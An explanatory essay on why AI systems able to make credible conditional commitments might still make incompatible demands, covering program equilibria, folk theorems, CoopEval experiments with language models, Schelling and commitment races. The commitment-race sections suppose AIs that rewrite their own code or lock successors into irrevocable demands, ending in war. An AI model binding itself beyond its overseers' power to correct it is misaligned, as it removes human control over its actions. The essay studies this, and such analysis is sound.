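# Why AIs that can make credible conditional commitments might still make incompatible demands

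## The puzzle and the terms it needs

In game theory, bargaining is any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, including haggling over a price, settling a lawsuit or negotiating a treaty between two states. Bargainers usually share an interest in agreeing, since a strike, a trial or a war harms both sides, but their interests conflict over what to agree on. Researchers on advanced AI study bargaining because AI systems may come to bargain with one another, and may have tools that human bargainers lack. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, June 2026) gives examples of what they could dispute, such as the division of computing power among stakeholders, the terms of a legal settlement, or the written specification of how a jointly trained successor AI should behave. The most important new tool would be proof. An AI that could inspect another with good enough instruments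 would not have to trust what the other said it would do.

It seems that such tools should make costly conflict rare. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why they might not. He imagines two AIs, Alice and Bob, who can make fully credible commitments, meaning that a commitment binds the agent that makes it and the other agent can check that it does. The commitments can also be conditional, so that what Alice must do depends on what Bob has committed to. Neither agent has strengths or weaknesses that the other cannot verify. Given all this, he writes, "why wouldn't they always coordinate on compatible demands?"

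A demand here is the share of the resource an agent insists on, and demands are compatible when all can be met at once. Miscoordination happens when agents commit to incompatible demands even though each would have preferred some available agreement.

DiGiovanni makes a fairly weak claim. He thinks that miscoordination is probably avoidable, and that rational agents probably don't have to risk damaging conflict. In an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he expected smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objected only to the arguments people gave for being sure of it. The dispute is therefore about whether avoiding conflict is guaranteed. Some writers think that conditional commitments are enough to secure agreement. Others think that an agent can do better, by its own standards, if it commits before it knows what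 the other side will demand. A third proposal is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that making them is no longer worthwhile.

### Two familiar causes of conflict

Political scientists have long worked on a similar puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the observation that, in hindsight, both sides would have done better to accept the eventual outcome without fighting. In his example, two parties can split $100 by agreement or, at a cost of $20 each, fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each between $30 and $70. In general, suppose one side wins a prize worth 1 with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any division that gives the first side between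 *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to war.

Why would rational parties miss a range that wide? Fearon finds two answers convincing. One is private information together with a motive to misrepresent it. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it gains by exaggerating them, so its rival cannot simply ask. The other is an inability to commit: a rising power may promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but nothing holds it to the promise, and its neighbour may prefer to fight now. (He also considers goods that nobody can divide, and finds this less persuasive, because side payments and lotteries can usually divide them.)

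The puzzle about AIs assumes away both causes. Commitments are credible, so no agreement fails for lack of enforcement, and there is no private information. DiGiovanni does not claim that real AIs will meet these conditions. He sets the two causes aside because he doubts that including them would change which remedies for AI conflict look most promising. There are also technical proposals for dealing with each. For private information, DiGiovanni and Clifton's poster *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* describes a device that discloses an agent's private facts if and only if the other agent's device would do the same and the other agent is committed to cooperating.

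Agents with no private information can still be uncertain about each other's commitments. Private information is about facts such as an army's strength or the value an agent places on the prize. Alice could know every such fact about Bob and still not know which commitment he chooses, because he has not chosen it yet or has chosen it where she cannot see.

In the simplest version of Fearon's model, one state seizes as much as it likes, and the second state sees this and either gives in or fights. When neither has private information, there is no war, because the first state takes exactly as much as the second will tolerate. But the model fixes who moves first, so the two states never make demands of each other, each hoping the other will adjust. When nothing fixes the order of moves, full information about strength and costs is no longer enough to determine a single settlement.

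### Bargaining problems and collective action problems

Conditional commitments are well regarded mostly because they help with problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a different kind of problem from incompatible demands. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 2.

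An ordinary promise does not help here, even a binding one. If Alice commits to cooperate no matter what, Bob still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no unilateral commitment brings the players to mutual cooperation in this game. A conditional one can. Alice commits to cooperate if and only if Bob's commitment would have him cooperate with her. Bob can now match her and get 2, or decline and get 1, and the temptation to exploit her has gone. (Theorists have ways to keep two such conditions from chasing each other in a circle.)

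This works because Alice and Bob already agree on the outcome they want. DiGiovanni describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as normally a collective action problem, in which the agents share a preferred alternative and need only a mechanism to reach it. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and the agents disagree about which one to choose. His standard examples are Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, and the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

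The condition "if and only if you do the same" doesn't work in a bargaining problem, because no single deal counts as "the same" for both agents. Alice can commit to a deal that gives her 70 out of 100, on condition that Bob commits to accepting 30. Bob can commit to a deal that gives him 70, on condition that Alice commits to accepting 30. Both commitments are conditional and verifiable, but they are incompatible.

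DiGiovanni notes that the line between the two kinds of problem is not perfectly sharp. Players of the Prisoner's Dilemma also have something to bargain over if they can tie their actions to a shared lottery. With the payoffs above, they could agree to a lottery with a 3/4 chance that both cooperate and a 1/4 chance that Alice alone defects. Alice then gets 2.25 on average and Bob gets 1.5. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but Alice prefers this lottery to plain cooperation, and Bob would prefer one that favors him.

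### Dividing 100

In a simple example, Alice and Bob are to divide 100 units of a resource, and each demands 30, 50 or 70. If the demands sum to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, each gets the conflict payoff of 0. The numbers are only illustrative. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first, then Bob's.

| | Bob demands 30 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
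| Alice demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Alice demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three of the nine combinations end in conflict, and in each, both agents would have preferred an even split. Without the option of demanding 50, the game is a version of Chicken, where the best response to a demand of 70 is 30 and the best response to 30 is 70.

A conflict payoff of 0 makes fighting costlier than Fearon's $30 does. By his formula, this widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. They then have more reason to agree but also more possible divisions to disagree about, since even a very small share now beats conflict.

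A strategy is *ex ante* optimal if it is best given the agent's uncertainty when choosing, and *ex post* optimal if it in fact leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would have. Suppose Alice has to choose a demand from the table without seeing Bob's. She thinks there is a 75% chance that he demands 30, a 15% chance that he demands 50 and a 10% chance that he demands 70. Demanding 30 gets her 30 for certain. Demanding 50 succeeds if Bob demands 30 or 50, so it gets her 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average. Demanding 70 succeeds only if Bob demands 30, so it gets her 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 on average. If she cares only about the average, 70 is the *ex ante* optimal demand. If Bob then demands 50, she gets nothing, and 50 would have been the *ex post* optimal demand.

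If Bob has the same beliefs about Alice, both demand 70 and both get 0. Each calculated correctly, but from beliefs that were far off. So the fact that conflict is always wasteful in hindsight does not show that agents will avoid it. To show that, one has to argue that capable agents would not hold such beliefs, or would not have to choose while so uncertain.

### Programs

Agents that can make conditional commitments have better ways to bargain than simply naming a number. DiGiovanni calls an agent's whole bargaining procedure its program. A program uses information about the other agent's program and other features of the situation to determine what the agent demands and what it does if the demands are incompatible.

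His example carries over to the division of 100. Alice's program might demand 70 if it is provable that Bob's program would give way to that demand. Otherwise it would demand 50, accept nothing less, and fight if that fails. Alice then gets 70 against a program that settles for 30 under pressure, and 50 against one that insists on an even split. Two copies of her program also split evenly, since neither gives way to a demand of 70. But her program ends up in conflict with one that demands 70 unconditionally. A conditional program can still have a minimum it will accept, and two programs' minimums can add up to more than 100.

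A program might respond to whether the two sides' initial demands would clash, or to whether the other program contains an unconditional demand. A revised version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the summer of 2026, adds that a program might also respond to whether the other agent inspected it before choosing a program of its own.

### Before and after the time T

DiGiovanni's model divides the interaction in two at *T*, the first time both agents know which single program the other has committed to. The revised version makes clear that *T* arrives when the agents have chosen their programs and verified each other's. Their own decisions can therefore hasten or delay *T*, and it need not be an external deadline.

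After *T*, the agents bargain. They credibly report their demands and what each will do if there is no deal, which might be to walk away from the resource or to fight for it. Either they agree on compatible demands and divide the resource accordingly, or they lock in incompatible ones and each carries out its fallback. Each agent now knows exactly what it is dealing with, but it can no longer choose a different program. Any further adjustment has to come from the programs, under rules the agents fixed earlier.

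Most of the strategy therefore happens before *T*, when an agent can do three kinds of thing. The first is to commit to some constraint on its program. The constraint may fix the full program or only part of it, such as a rule never to accept less than 50. It may also be quite indirect. For example, Alice could hand her remaining decisions to a successor system, or commit to a particular theory of how to make decisions. News of a commitment may take time to reach the other side.

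An agent can also open or close a channel through which it learns what the other has committed to, such as a server that both sides trust. DiGiovanni explains that Alice might close one if she has a sophisticated program in mind but cannot yet credibly commit to it. If the channel stays open in the meantime, Bob may commit to a high demand in the hope that she will adapt to it. By closing the channel, she tries to show him that this would not work. DiGiovanni notes that the move is risky because Bob may be doing the same.

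Everything else counts as preparation: thinking through more strategies, say, or developing the means to make more advanced commitments.

### What the model leaves open

The model assumes that commitments are credible and that there is no private information. It also simplifies by having only two agents interact at a time, so reputation with third parties plays no explicit part, and by leaving out the choices of the AIs' human developers.

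In other respects, it assumes less than most formal work. The earlier theory of "program games", on which DiGiovanni builds, has agents choose their programs simultaneously, but here they don't have to. They also don't have to commit all at once, and their capabilities may change over time. They may or may not be able to force each other to submit to verification. They don't have to share a theory of decision-making or maximise expected utility, which means weighing each outcome's value by its probability, as Alice did above.

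DiGiovanni cares most about the omission of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, each of which is best against the others, and standard game theory predicts that rational agents will end up in one. The table above has three in which each agent names a number: 30 for Alice and 70 for Bob, 50 each, and 70 for Alice and 30 for Bob. None of them involves conflict. But if Alice and Bob each play their part in the equilibrium that favours them, both demand 70 and both get 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton define miscoordination as agents playing strategies from different equilibria because their beliefs differ.

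Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium agents will play "equilibrium selection". DiGiovanni thinks that citing equilibrium selection identifies the difficulty but doesn't explain why agents with such powerful means of commitment would fail to overcome it. He also criticizes his own 2023 answer, which was that an agent who waits to learn the other's demand loses the chance to influence the bargain. He now says this argument was imprecise about what "influence" means and about which kinds of "waiting" cause that loss.

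## The case that conditional commitments are enough for agreement

The optimistic view is that conflict is wasteful, so whenever Alice and Bob fight, a better-designed commitment should have been able to make both of them better off. If their commitments can depend on each other in any way they like, it's hard to see what would stop them from achieving that gain. A series of theorems, beginning with work on computer programs that read each other's code, gives this view considerable support.

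### Submitting programs instead of moves

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each write a computer program to choose their move. Each program can read the others' text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program instead, that player faces defection and, with the payoffs used earlier, gets at most 1 instead of 2. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

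Comparing the programs' texts keeps the two conditions from depending on each other in a circle. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the danger with two retailers who both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Tennenholtz's program avoids this problem because it responds to the other program's text and doesn't have to wait for its action.

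The same construction works for any game, given a target outcome and a punishment. Each program plays its part of the target if all the programs match. If one differs, the others hold its owner to its threat point, which is the lowest payoff they can force on a player that responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz shows that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point.

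In the division of 100, Bob can always get 30 by demanding 30, and Alice can limit him to that by demanding 70. The threat point is therefore 30 for each of them, and an even split gives both more. To reach that split, both agents submit a program that demands 50 against an identical program and 70 against any other. Bob gets 50 if he submits this program and at most 30 if he submits a different one.

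Kalai and colleagues generalise this. Their players choose commitment devices. A device is anything that fixes a player's move based on the device the other player chose, such as a lawyer with instructions or a promise to match a rival's advertised price. Players can also play the original game without committing. For any finite two-player game, they prove that a single collection of devices has equilibria covering every achievable pair of payoffs at or above the threat points. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. The original folk theorems concern players who meet repeatedly and can punish each other later, whereas here the players need to meet only once.

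The proof also covers outcomes that require a shared lottery. Each player submits a description of the lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to draw the outcome. Neither player can rig the draw, because the fraction is truly random as long as one of the numbers is. If the descriptions differ, both players carry out their fallback moves as punishment.

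Lotteries matter for bargaining because some goods can't be divided. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players want a single item, and each chooses to insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that player gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. A contract can require each player to submit a sealed 1 or 2, then give the item to the first player if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. Each player can then guarantee itself an average of 2.5 by choosing its number at random.

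### Adding private facts

Optimists also argue that good enough commitments could deal with private information, which the puzzle about Alice and Bob sets aside. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and Country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength, but inspectors would also learn where its weak point is, and Country 1 could then attack there. Without inspections, Country 1 leaves the weak point alone, because it would have to guess between two locations and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a strong Country 2 ends up at war.

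Conditional disclosure can solve this problem. Country 2 commits to admit inspectors only if Country 1's device will carry out an agreed peaceful split. A country that submits any other device learns nothing and faces punishment. Secrecy matters because a deviator who knew the other side's private facts might avoid the punishment.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that every player, whatever its private facts, finds at least as good as being punished. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had proved a similar result for players who cannot verifiably disclose anything, but it covers only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about their private facts. Verified disclosure removes that restriction. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard and note that neither current AI systems nor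 human institutions are transparent enough to meet it.

### An equilibrium that reading destroys

The theorems so far show that good outcomes can be stable. The optimist would also like to show that bad outcomes are not, and a small calculation partly supports this.

Suppose Alice and Bob name their demands simultaneously, and each demands 70 with probability 4/7 and 30 with probability 3/7. If Alice demands 30, she gets 30 for certain. If she demands 70, she succeeds only when Bob demands 30, so she averages 3/7 × 70 = 30. If she demands 50, she averages 3/7 × 50, or about 21. She can't do better than 30, and neither can Bob, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet they both demand 70, and end in conflict, in 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/49 of their encounters, or about 33%.

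Suppose Bob draws his demand in the same way and submits a program that always makes that demand, while Alice submits a program that reads his demand and claims the rest. She gets 70 when he demands 30 and 30 when he demands 70, so her average is 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 30, or about 47. This is much better than she did before, so the old mixture is no longer an equilibrium. Their demands are now always compatible, and Bob gains too, since his average rises to about 53.

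This is the most persuasive form of the optimistic argument, because Alice can make the improvement without goodwill or an agreement with Bob. But once her program always takes the remainder, Bob does best by always demanding 70, which leaves her with 30. That split is efficient, though Alice may reasonably ask why she should be the one who adapts.

The argument also needs Bob's demand to be settled by the time Alice's program reads his. Tennenholtz allows a program to output probabilities, and reading such a program reveals only the odds of each demand, not which one Bob will end up making. If Bob's program always outputs the 4/7 mixture, no program Alice submits can earn her more than 30 on average, so the wasteful equilibrium survives. Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees this, since 30 each is no lower than the threat points. So even flexible commitments like these don't make every equilibrium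 efficient.

### Programs from different equilibria

The more serious difficulty is that an equilibrium only describes agents who have already reached it. Alice and Bob each have to choose a program, and the theorems support several good choices. One program is written for a 50/50 split, another for 70 to Alice and 30 to Bob, and a third for 30 to Alice and 70 to Bob. Each program demands its player's share of that split if the other program's text is identical, and otherwise demands 70 as punishment. The payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

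| | Bob submits 50/50 | Bob submits 70/30 | Bob submits 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice submits 50/50 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice submits 70/30 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Alice submits 30/70 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 30, 70 |

Six of the nine combinations end in conflict, compared with three of nine when the agents simply named numbers. The punishments are to blame. If the texts differ, each program treats the other as a deviator and demands 70. (A milder punishment is available. The 4/7 mixture also holds a deviator to 30, and with it, mismatched programs would fight only about a third of the time.)

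Better programs don't remove the unequal equilibria either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game remains an equilibrium among programs, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays their original strategy. If Bob's program always demands 70, no program Alice writes can get her more than 30.

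A common complaint about Tennenholtz's construction is that it requires identical texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the resulting equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program instead of comparing texts. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a simple one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1% probability it cooperates without simulating, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. The 1% chance guarantees that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to private information, but their programs are slightly exploitable. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1%, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

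These repairs are useful because analysing code can be unreliable. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that it was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of Prisoner's Dilemma programs that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. But a program that simulates its opponent still needs a definition of cooperation, which is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the division of 100. Suppose Alice's program checks whether Bob's would demand 30, and Bob's checks whether Alice's would demand 50. Both checks fail (except on the rare occasions when a program cooperates outright), and both programs punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem at the end of their paper, writing that agents will also need to coordinate on target outcomes or be flexible about them.

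Kalai and colleagues also concede that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination" because there are so many. They compare this to a real estate office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two picking the same contract without communication, but think it fairly likely with ordinary non-binding talk, since real buyers and sellers manage it.

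Optimists expect most pairs of capable agents to reach agreement, which is a fair reason not to treat clashes as the normal case. But a buyer and seller who disagree can usually try again, while Alice and Bob may not be able to if they have already made binding commitments. Talking doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since Alice has an incentive to announce that she will sign only the contract that gives her 70.

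### What language models did with four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find the cooperative equilibria that exist in theory, giving them four kinds of help. Under repetition, the same players face each other again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, players change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before. Under mediation, they can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Under contracting, they can agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

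The researchers first prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If every player strictly prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the game, each mechanism can support that outcome in equilibrium, provided that repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and reputations carry enough information. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and universal defection remains one. Tewolde adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a language model will recognise it, select it or carry it out correctly.

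The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They played in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The main results come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma (where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other), a trust game and a three-player public goods game. A fifth game, a stag hunt, served as a baseline. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

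| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not applicable |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not applicable |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

These numbers give reason to hope that selfish agents will use commitments well. But mechanisms with nearly the same guarantee ranged from 0.227 to 0.801, so it would be a mistake to read too much into a folk theorem.

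None of the five games was a true bargaining problem. In each of the four dilemmas, only one of the outcomes that every player strictly prefers to mutual defection is efficient, so the players have no competing efficient outcomes to bargain over. The theorem doesn't settle disputes between efficient outcomes either. In the division of 100, it would allow a 50/50 split to replace the wasteful mixture, but it can't rank that split against 70/30, because neither is better for both agents.

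Contracting came closest to bargaining because it let models shift payoffs between themselves. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.557 and was, in the researchers' judgment, sometimes "overly nice". However, the rules prevented two models from holding out for different contracts. Every player proposed a contract, all players voted for the proposals they approved of, and only the winner could take effect, with ties broken at random. Alice and Bob would first have to agree to use such a vote.

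In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but a player who expects the other to stay away does better hunting hare alone. The game has two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may well do better, but the result shows that agents can miss the outcome they all prefer even when their interests don't conflict. Tewolde and colleagues left games between programs that can read each other's code to future work. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does test language models that submit such programs, in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

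### Why "equilibrium selection" is not yet an explanation

Alice and Bob face an equilibrium selection problem, but having several equilibria doesn't by itself cause a clash. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, yet disagreement about which to use rarely causes collisions.

Alice and Bob also have options that aren't in the table of three texts, such as talking first, holding a vote, or writing programs that accept more than one target. An explanation of miscoordination has to show what stops them from using these options, or why using them wouldn't be enough. DiGiovanni wants the mechanism spelled out because different explanations lead to different predictions about how AIs would bargain.

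Agents might make incompatible demands because they expect different things of each other. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* raises the possibility that even arbitrarily capable agents have different prior beliefs, or different ways of reasoning with limited computation. Timing might also be the cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, where the other side finds out only after a delay. Both AIs could have made their demands conditional instead, so an explanation of the clash has to include why either of them would prefer not to.

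## The case for committing before the other side's demand is known

An AI that could make its demand depend on the other side's may still prefer not to, because a bargainer known to adjust gives the other side a reason to ask for more. DiGiovanni built an argument on this idea in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. It has four steps:

1. Conflict is always worse for everyone *ex post*. Whenever two agents fight, some agreement would have left both of them better off.
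2. Agents choose their strategies while they are uncertain about each other, so the best strategy *ex ante* may turn out badly.
3. An agent that waits to learn the other's demand before making its own loses the chance to influence the bargain.
4. So an early demand that risks conflict can be *ex ante* optimal, even for an agent that knows how wasteful conflict is.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell writes that formal work on war has mostly started from this "inefficiency puzzle" since the mid-1990s. DiGiovanni treats the step as true by definition and denies only that it determines what agents will choose beforehand.

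As for the second step, the puzzle rules out private information, but not uncertainty about commitments. Suppose Alice and Bob would each win a fight half the time, and both know it. They could divide the resource according to those odds instead of fighting, which DiGiovanni calls a "mock fight" deal. But many other deals would also leave both better off than fighting. If a fight would do them both enough harm, Alice can truthfully say this about a deal that gives her nearly everything, and Bob can truthfully say the same about a deal that gives him nearly everything.

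The third step gives each AI a reason to commit before it knows the other's demand. If one AI's program always claims whatever is left, the other has a reason to demand 70. DiGiovanni wrote that by waiting "you lose the opportunity to influence the bargain with your commitment", though he later found this wording imprecise.

Bob could commit to refusing high demands, expecting Alice to see this and make a lower one. But in the discussion under his post, DiGiovanni argues that Alice can use the same reasoning. If she has visibly committed to 70, Bob should see that and adapt.

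### When demanding 70 is worth the risk

Suppose Bob must demand either 50 or 70 of the 100 units. He is sure that Alice will accept an even split, so demanding 50 gets him 50. He thinks that if he commits to 70, she will settle for 30 with probability *q*. Otherwise she will insist on 50, and both will get nothing. Demanding 70 would therefore get him 70*q* on average, which is more than 50 when *q* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

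Bob needs less confidence if conflict is less bad for him. If he would get 30 from fighting, as in Fearon's example, demanding 70 is worth 70*q* + 30(1 − *q*), which is more than 50 when *q* is above 1/2. He needs more confidence if he dislikes risk. If he values units by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less to him than the last, and conflict is worth nothing, *q* has to be above about 0.85. A higher demand lowers the *q* he needs. If conflict is worth nothing and he is neutral about risk, demanding 90 is worth more than 50 when *q* is above 5/9. But Alice is presumably less willing to settle for 10 than for 30, so *q* would be lower too.

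Now suppose that conflict gives each agent 0, that both care only about their average payoff, and that each puts *q* at 0.75. Each expects 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 from demanding 70 and 50 from the safer demand, so both demand 70 and get 0. Each has taken a large risk for an expected gain of 2.5. Bob was also wrong to think that 50 was safe, because Alice had committed to 70 and he would have got nothing by demanding 50 either. Whether two capable agents could both reasonably put *q* at 0.75 is a separate question.

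Whether Bob demands 50 or 70, he is committing early. If he had waited, and Alice had known it, she could have left him with 30. So the third step of the argument explains why he might commit to 50 instead of waiting, but only his beliefs about Alice explain why he would demand 70 instead. An agent could accept the case for committing early and still make a fair demand.

### Schelling's letters

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is not very convincing, so he signs an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house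 is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling points out two weaknesses in this tactic. The seller may commit to $19,000 first. He may also offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so it does better to take the money. An AI that binds itself through its own code, with no third party who could release it, would not have the second problem.

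Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side also knows the worst price the other would accept, the first firm offer wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible positions, and there is no sale. Schelling adds that each side must consider how likely it is that the other has already signed or soon will, which is much like Bob's problem of estimating *q*.

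This puzzle from 1956 is nearly the same as the one about Alice and Bob. The commitments are absolute and neither side hides its limits, yet the two sides can still fail to agree. Schelling's bargainers lack a conditional letter. The buyer could write that he will pay no more than $16,000 unless the seller has already signed for $19,000, in which case he will pay that. This would protect him from stalemate, but a seller who knew about the clause would hurry to sign for $19,000, and the buyer would lose the advantage he wanted from committing.

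Schelling also notes that being unable to receive messages can help a bargainer. The other side's commitment can't deter a bargainer who doesn't hear about it, and if the other side knows this, it has to hold back to avoid a stalemate. Alice tries something similar when she closes a channel in DiGiovanni's later model.

People use weaker versions of these tactics. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders can no longer accept less than $2. Governments point to a legislature that has limited what they can concede and won't meet again in time to change those limits. Neither side is quite sure how strong such commitments are, and Schelling warns that any of these tactics can commit one side to a demand that the other can't meet.

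### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applied this reasoning to AI. He considers agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, even if this rewards the threatener. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

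Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. Alice can be first even if she signs later than Bob, provided that he learns about her commitment before making his own and she hasn't yet learned about his.

Committing early leaves an agent less time to think. Kokotajlo considers the objection that a smart agent would foresee a bad outcome and choose a better commitment. He replies that agents would weigh the value of further thought, but that the incentive to commit early would lead them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. Each agent gains by committing earlier, even though the group would gain if they all learned more first.

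In his main example, neither AI is trying to exploit the other. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into war.

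The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are well-known proposals for dividing things fairly. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the plain division of 100, both give each side 50. Suppose instead that Bob has no use for more than 50 units, while Alice values all 100 equally. The Nash solution is still an even split, since 50 × 50 is the largest product available. But the most Alice could gain is 100 and the most Bob could gain is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 and 33. If Alice has bound herself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob has bound himself to the Nash solution, she insists on 67, he insists on 50, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

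Experiments with people suggest that disagreement over which standard of division to use can prevent a deal. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes a series run by Roth and his collaborators, in which pairs of subjects had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline or get nothing. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. One natural standard is an equal division of tickets, and another is equal expected winnings, which gives 80 tickets to the subject with the $5 prize, since 80% of $5 and 20% of $20 are both $4. When both subjects knew both prizes, their agreements averaged about halfway between these two divisions. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. Failure was most common when both subjects knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when it was not public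 knowledge who knew what. These subjects could exchange messages and revise their proposals until the deadline, whereas AIs that had already bound themselves could not.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might have more trouble with this than humans do. An AI could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and could probably prove that commitment to others more easily. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. He doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default, and he isn't certain the problem is big.

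DiGiovanni also uses the phrase "commitment races", but he does not rely on the idea, often associated with it, that agents in a hurry make "dumb" commitments. He calls a commitment dumb if it is a mistake even *ex ante*, because the agent ignored information or skipped some reflection that would not have weakened its bargaining position. For example, an agent might clash with another only because it never thought of some impartial compromise.

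Some writers think that "updateless" agents would escape this. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its present information, so it does not need to rush into commitments. An "open-minded" updateless agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni doubts whether agents could reliably decide this way and prove to others that they do, but he grants that if they could, it might well solve the problem of the dumb commitments.

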